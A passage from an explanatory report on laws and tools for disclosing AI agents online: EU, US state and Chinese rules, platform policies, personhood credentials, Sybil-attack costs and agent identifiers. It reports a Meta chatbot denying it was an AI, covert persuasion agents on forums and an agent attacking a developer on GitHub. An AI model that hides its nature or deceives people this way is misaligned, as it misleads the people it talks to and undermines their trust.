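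Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, delayed only this one of Article 50's transparency duties, giving providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. An invisible mark does not fulfil the separate duty to tell people they are interacting with AI, which the Omnibus did not delay.

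The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). It includes practical guidance on labels, such as an EU icon that deployers can use (Jones Day, *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). The code does not cover how to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, which providers decide for themselves.

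Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, so a forum's moderators could report a covert agent, but the authorities would still have to find out who provided it.

### California and other US states

California passed its bot law in 2018, when legislators were mainly worried about deception in sales and elections. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* gives the text. It is illegal to use a bot to communicate with someone in California online if the user

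- intends to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity,
- does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and
- aims to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

All three conditions must hold, and anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are "not the result of a person". An operator who writes a sizable share of the posts could therefore argue that the account is not a bot.

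An agent could break this law by posing as a nurse to recommend a brand of vitamins or as a voter to swing a referendum, but not merely by arguing about teachers' pay or relationships. The law would probably not have applied to the agents on ChangeMyView, even when their readers were in California, because they were not selling anything or campaigning in an election. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the intent required in commercial cases may often be hard to prove.

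Wilson's bill, AB 410, would have closed most of this gap. It covered accounts and applications used for any purpose, if a reasonable person could take them for human and generative AI produced substantially all their output. Operators would have had to ensure that a bot disclosed that it was a bot in its first communication with a person, answered truthfully when asked and never tried to mislead anyone about what it was. Each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $1,000. The bill would also have removed the provision that the law imposes no duty on online platforms.

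The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, Microsoft supported it, and the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no opposition. But a committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

Other state laws mostly apply to particular kinds of business. Maine's law covers AI used in trade with consumers (MultiState, *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*). Utah's rule is more limited, and a business usually has to disclose its AI to an ordinary consumer only if the consumer asks (Wiley Rein, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*). California added a law on customer service in September 2026, which CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) summarises.

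| Law | When disclosure is required | Does it cover an agent posing as a person on a forum? |
|---|---|---|
| Maine, 2025 | A reasonable consumer would think the AI was human | Only if it is doing business with consumers |
| Utah, amended 2025 | A consumer clearly asks; without being asked in high-risk dealings such as health or legal advice | Only in dealings with consumers |
| California, customer service, 2026 | A reasonable person would be misled by the chatbot of a business with over $500 million in annual revenue | No, unless it provides customer service for such a business |

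Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which typically keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to AI. New York's law, for example, requires this at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and every three hours if the interaction continues. Washington's will also forbid providers to let a companion chatbot claim to be human.

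These laws are written for users who have chosen to talk to a chatbot, but someone who receives a reply on a forum has not made that choice. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use wider definitions that include any bot that simulates human conversation. Their laws could arguably cover a forum agent, but they also contain exceptions, and their duties are designed for companies with users.

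Most of the twelve laws require disclosure only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, according to ZwillGen. Such a law covers more agents as they become more convincing, without being amended. However, the operator has to judge how convincing the agent is, and an operator who would rather not disclose has a reason to underestimate this. Colorado, Georgia, New York, Rhode Island and Washington avoid this problem by requiring disclosure in every case.

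### China's labels for generated text

China has approached disclosure mainly by regulating content. Rules on "deep synthesis" that took effect in January 2023 require providers to label text from services that imitate a person in conversation or writing, if it could mislead the public. More detailed measures that took effect on 1 September 2025 require providers to add visible labels to such text and hidden labels to file metadata. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check for labels and add their own where needed.

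These rules cover text that an agent posts on a public forum, even if the account uses a personal name and sells nothing. They also impose duties on the person who posts and on the platform, which the EU and California rules mostly do not. Because the label is attached to the text, readers learn that software wrote a comment, but not necessarily that software runs the account.

Enforcement is likely to be hardest for short comments. Text pasted into a forum usually loses any hidden label, so the platform must rely on the poster's honesty or on its own detection. The Chinese rules let platforms label content as suspected AI output if they find signs that AI wrote it. As with bot detectors on Twitter, even a low error rate could put this label on many comments that people wrote themselves.

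### What platforms require

The EU's AI Act does not require platforms that only host other people's AI-generated content to label it, although the Commission encourages them to keep existing labels visible. The Digital Services Act has a provision on marking deceptive images, audio and video on very large platforms, but the provision does not mention text. Platforms have therefore had a lot of freedom to set their own rules for automated accounts.

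Twitter, now X, introduced a label for automated accounts in February 2022. The label shows which account manages the bot, but only if the owner switches it on. Since March 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic video that they have made or substantially altered with AI. The rule does not cover the accounts that comment on videos. A platform can therefore have a detailed policy on AI content and still tell users little about which participants are artificial.

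In 2023, Meta added chatbots modelled on celebrities to Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each conversation carried the words "AI by Meta" and a notice that AI had generated the messages. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts that when WIRED asked one of these bots, a chef called Max, whether it was an AI, the bot denied it and called itself "the real deal". Meta replied that it disclosed the AI at the start of the chat and under the bot's name. Under the EU's current guidelines, the notice alone would not be enough, because a system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks.

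Operators who want to stay hidden have often ignored platform rules, as the Zurich researchers did on ChangeMyView and the operator of the fox8 network did on Twitter. These cases show that covert operation is possible. The share of operators who comply is unknown, because nobody knows how many covert agents remain undetected. Many helpful bots on Reddit, including AutoModerator, are openly automated.

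### Objections and replies

The objection with the most experimental support is that disclosure reduces cooperation. In several of the experiments described earlier, people cooperated less with partners they believed to be bots or offered them worse terms. Labelling an agent that is helping a group could therefore leave everyone worse off.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that the loss of cooperation varies, since people cooperated readily with an openly artificial partner once they could talk to it. Labels also let people learn which agents are reliable. And a group that benefits from concealment depends on a false belief, which its members will abandon if someone discovers the truth. Those who defend disclosure as a right would accept some loss of cooperation anyway, since people may reasonably prefer a worse result to being deceived.

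Labels may also stigmatise people who rely on AI to communicate, such as people writing in a second language or those with a disability that makes typing difficult. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch et al., 2019) found that when people knew AI had written some of a set of Airbnb host profiles, they had less trust in hosts whose profiles they suspected AI had written. This supports the worry about stigma, but the experiment did not test labels on people who need the help.

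The EU's rules reduce this risk by treating such software as a tool. A person who uses AI to help write messages doesn't have to disclose an AI interaction, and output from software that only does standard editing doesn't have to be marked. The distinction is harder to apply when an agent writes whole replies and its user approves them after only a glance. The Commission accepts that the interaction doesn't have to be disclosed if people properly review the replies and send them themselves, but it warns against using the mere possibility of review to avoid the duty.

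Honest labels can also make unlabelled agents more credible. Suppose 30 of 100 accounts on a forum are agents, and 20 of those carry a label. Of the 80 unlabelled accounts, 10 are agents, or 12.5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of all accounts. A reader has good reason to trust an unlabelled account more than she did before labelling, but she will trust it too much if she assumes that every agent carries a label.

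The earlier example of favours shows how this could leave her worse off. People return a favour 80 per cent of the time and agents 20 per cent, and she gains 1 point if a stranger returns hers and loses 3 if not. If all unlabelled accounts were people, she would gain an average of 0.2 points per favour. But some are agents, so unlabelled accounts return only 72.5 per cent of favours and she loses an average of 0.1 points. If there were no labels and she knew that 30 per cent of all accounts were agents, she would offer no favours and lose nothing.

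Pennycook and colleagues found such an effect with news in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), where putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without a warning. Researchers would need to test separately whether AI labels have the same effect on trust in unlabelled accounts, ideally by varying how many agents comply. A platform could reduce the risk by telling users that an account without a label may still be an agent, though this would bring back some of the suspicion that labels were meant to remove.

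The most obvious objection to disclosure laws is that people who run covert agents to deceive others will not label them. The fox8 operator was already using stolen photographs, so another rule would have made little difference. Disclosure laws can still change the behaviour of companies that could lose their reputation, customers or money. The EU's approach makes particular sense here because one provider's design can affect thousands of operators who would never have read the law.

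This works less well when operators build their own agents. The AI Act's disclosure duties apply to open-source AI systems, but not to providers of free and open-source models or tools that are not complete systems. Someone who combines these parts into an agent may become responsible for disclosure, but is unlikely to comply if they built the agent to deceive. Enforcement then depends on linking the agent to its operator or giving people a way to prove they are human, and a duty to disclose cannot solve these technical problems by itself.

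## Proof of personhood and identifiers for agents

A forum can ban a covert agent, but the agent's operator can open another account within minutes. The operator can also run many accounts at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. If a forum poll stands at 100 votes for a proposal and 200 against, one person with 101 extra accounts can reverse the result. Reviews, petitions and upvotes have the same weakness. In 2017, when the US telecoms regulator asked the public about repealing its net neutrality rules, bots sent it nearly 18 million comments, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024).

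Older defences tried to make accounts harder to open. One was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, but by 2010 people were solving CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar per thousand (Porcelli, 2026, *Clear Human Web*), and programs can now solve them too. Email addresses and phone numbers help little, because one person can get many. John Douceur showed in 2002 that Sybil attacks are always possible unless a central authority certifies identities. Somebody therefore has to check that each participant is a different person, preferably without learning what everyone does online.

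### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, designed not to reveal which person. Under Adler and colleagues' proposal, an issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder uses a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer compare records.

Suppose Ada applies to her government for a credential. The issuer checks her passport and confirms that nobody has used its number to get a credential before. Her phone creates two linked numbers: a private key, which she keeps secret, and a public key, which the issuer adds to its list of valid keys. The issuer records that the passport number has been used, but doesn't need to record which key is hers.

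When a forum asks for proof, Ada's phone proves that it holds the private key to one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. This is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose Ada has a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Ada says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she would have less than a one in a million chance of guessing correctly every time. Her correct answers convince him that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

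The forum also has to check whether Ada already has an account, so her phone combines her private key with the forum's name to compute a number called a nullifier. The same key and forum always give the same nullifier, so the forum can detect if she tries to open a second account or return after a ban. A marketplace would see an unrelated number, and neither site could recover her key from its number.

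The scheme protects only the credential. Websites may still recognise Ada by her browser or network address.

### Who could issue credentials

Issuers differ mainly in how they check that an applicant doesn't already have a credential:

| Issuer | How it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| States | Existing documents, such as passports or tax numbers | Some people have no documents |
| World, a private project | A scan of the iris | People must trust its operator with biometric data |
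| Networks such as BrightID and Proof of Humanity | Members vouch for newcomers | One person can join through separate social circles |

Every EU country must offer its residents a free digital identity wallet, an app that holds a state-certified identity, by December 2026. The wallet must generate a different pseudonym for each service, according to *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)* from AEPD, Spain's data protection authority. But Porcelli points out that the current design lets a user hold several pseudonyms at the same service, or delete one and get another. A forum could therefore learn that a commenter is a real person without being able to tell whether it had already banned her. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025) suggests limiting the number of pseudonyms each user can have per platform to combat troll accounts. Such a limit remains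 a requirement in the EU's plans, but no wallet supports it yet.

Porcelli proposes a way to use the wallets in the meantime. One issuer would check a person's wallet and sign a batch of digital tokens without seeing them, like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. A website could accept a token without learning whose it was. Each token opens only one session and gives the site no lasting pseudonym, so the design suits reading better than posting, where moderators need to recognise people they have banned.

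World has signed up more people than other projects of its kind. Its best-known method is the Orb, a device that scans people's irises in person. World had verified 10 million people by January 2025 (Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*). By April 2026 it reported 17.9 million, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In July one of its investors, Eightco (2026), reported more than 18 million, which suggests that growth has slowed. Eightco also counted over 39 million people in World's network, fewer than half of whom had been to an Orb.

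Tinder is extending a pilot of World's system from Japan to the United States so that users can show there is a real person behind a profile, and Zoom plans to use it to counter impersonation on video calls. According to Axios, each company chooses whether to require an Orb scan, a government ID or only a selfie, so "Verified by World" can mean different things on different sites. A selfie is much weaker evidence than the other two, since AI can produce a realistic one.

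Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company behind World, and *Personhood credentials* has three lead authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI. The paper endorses no particular system and recommends having several issuers so that people can choose one they trust. But someone with credentials from three issuers can open three accounts on a forum that accepts them all.

### The price of 10,000 accounts

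A limit of one account per person doesn't make a Sybil attack impossible, because an operator can buy or borrow other people's credentials. Suppose an ordinary account costs 50 cents to open and people will sell the use of a credential for $25. The second figure is a guess, based on a marketplace described by Porcelli where AI agents offer people a median of $25 for tasks that include credential fraud. Ignoring the 50 cents where a credential is needed, 10,000 accounts on one forum would cost:

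| Forum's rule | Credentials needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | $5,000 |
| One account per person | 10,000 | $250,000 |
| Three accounts per person | 3,334 | $83,350 |
| One account per person, with credentials renewed every three months | 40,000 over a year | $1,000,000 a year |

The limit makes the attack 50 times as expensive. The operator also has to find 10,000 willing people, any of whom might report the scheme. Each ban costs the operator a $25 credential instead of a 50-cent account.

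Attacking several forums would be cheaper per account. The operator could use the same 10,000 credentials to open 10,000 accounts on each of ten forums, at $2.50 an account. The pseudonyms are unlinkable, which protects Ada's privacy but would also prevent the forums from discovering, by comparing pseudonyms, that they had the same fake members.

The row with renewals assumes that the operator has to pay the sellers again for each renewal. Without renewal, an attacker can buy credentials once and use them indefinitely, as *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* (2026) points out. Adler and colleagues therefore want credentials to expire or require regular checks that the original holder still has them.

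There is good evidence that some people will sell access to their credentials. Idena, a blockchain project, required its members to take tests at the same time, so that nobody could easily take them for two accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that 23 entities nevertheless controlled at least about 40 per cent of its accounts by May 2022. Most of the hidden pools of accounts belonged to "puppeteers", who at best paid participants for access to their keys. A state credential might cost more to buy than an Idena account, particularly if selling it were a crime. Cryptographers have designed tokens that put the seller's secret at risk when a buyer uses them, but these are not yet part of any standard.

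### What a credential cannot show

A person can verify an account and then let an agent write everything on it. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an agent and has it deceive matches. Limiting each person to one profile reduces the harm but doesn't help the people who meet that profile. A "verified person" badge might even make them more trusting. Porcelli deliberately allows such delegation and describes the proof as showing only that a person vouches for the software making the request.

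A forum that requires credentials would also exclude some people. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and an EU wallet doesn't help someone who lives elsewhere or has no suitable phone. Making credentials optional would be less harsh, but others might then treat people without one as bots. Those people could include dissidents with good reason to avoid any system connected to their government.

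Issuers would gain power over who can take part. A state could refuse to issue or renew a critic's credential. It could also issue thousands of credentials to invented people and use them for propaganda, and a forum that trusted the issuer would have no simple way to tell. Independent audits might catch this, and a forum could drop an issuer it no longer trusted. Privacy depends on the details of the system. A critic of the EU wallet quoted in *EUDI wallet*, a 2024 article on the German site netzpolitik.org, said its rules contained a backdoor allowing law enforcement to trace every pseudonym to a person.

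### Identifying agents and their operators

Another approach is to leave people anonymous and identify the agents. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier, so that two chat sessions with the same model would have different identifiers. The identifier would come with information such as the system's safety documentation, its past incidents and the company running it. It would also link the copy to any agents that created it and any that it created.

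A user's agent might create several others, possibly run by different companies, to make scam phone calls. If the telephone service records each calling agent's identifier, then when victims complain, the police could ask the companies for their records and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that an ordinary access token, which lets software use an account, cannot connect an agent's activity across different services or trace a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

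An identifier system needs protection against forgery, because a scammer could otherwise copy an innocent person's identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest digital signatures that bind the identifier to what the agent sends. They also warn that an identifier used for a long time could reveal a lot about its user, as website cookies do.

Wikipedia already requires each approved bot to have a known operator. *AICID* (2026) proposes something similar for AI systems that write scientific papers. Anyone registering a system would have to log in with an ORCID, an identifier that many researchers use, and would be accountable if the system fabricated data. A comparable rule on GitHub would have given Scott Shambaugh someone to contact when an agent attacked him, if the operator had registered truthfully.

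Adler and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an agent proves that a real person is behind it without naming them. A service could then suspend the person if the agent misbehaved, but a victim would still not know whom to sue.

Standards for identifying agents are at an early stage. The Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a method that lets an automated program sign its requests to a website with a key listed in a public directory. The signature can identify the program's operator, but the group's work does not cover identifying the end user the program acts for, who may be the person most responsible for a misleading post.

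Identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco, which included a session on tracing delegation, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). Flanagan, who also co-authored *Personhood credentials*, asks what the identifiers would mean for the people the agents act for. In October, the US standards agency NIST published design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). US government agencies still had no unified system for identifying agents in August, intelligence official Doug Cossa said in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

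The software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on early commercial tools that check whether a real person approved certain actions by an AI system.

### How past campaigns would have fared

If Reddit had allowed only one account per person, the Zurich researchers would have needed 33 credentials for their experiment on ChangeMyView. At $25 each, these would have cost $825, which is hardly a deterrent. With only their own credentials, the researchers could still have posted all 1,532 comments from a few accounts, at about 13 a day over four months, and the comments would have been just as persuasive. But the supposed trauma counsellor and some of the other invented people would have shared a posting history, and a suspicious reader could have spotted the contradictions.

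The limit would have mattered more for the fox8 network on Twitter. Credentials for its 1,140 accounts would have cost $28,500, a lot for accounts with so few followers. Credentials for the 18 million comments to the US telecoms regulator would have cost $450 million, if that many people had been willing to sell.

Agent identifiers alone probably would not have stopped any of these campaigns. Even if the model's output had carried an identifier, the operators could have copied the text without it and posted as people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that services used by both people and agents may struggle to require identifiers. Identifiers could have helped more after discovery, because investigators who found one suspicious fox8 account could have traced the others through their common operator.

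A forum could close part of this gap by requiring every account to show either a personhood credential or an agent identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest a version of this rule in which anything that fails a test for humans must present an identifier or accept restrictions. Covert operators would have to buy or borrow credentials, which would make large campaigns expensive but leave small ones affordable. The rule would do little against campaigns staffed by people, such as Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, because each employee could have honestly verified one account and used it to post whatever the employer wanted.
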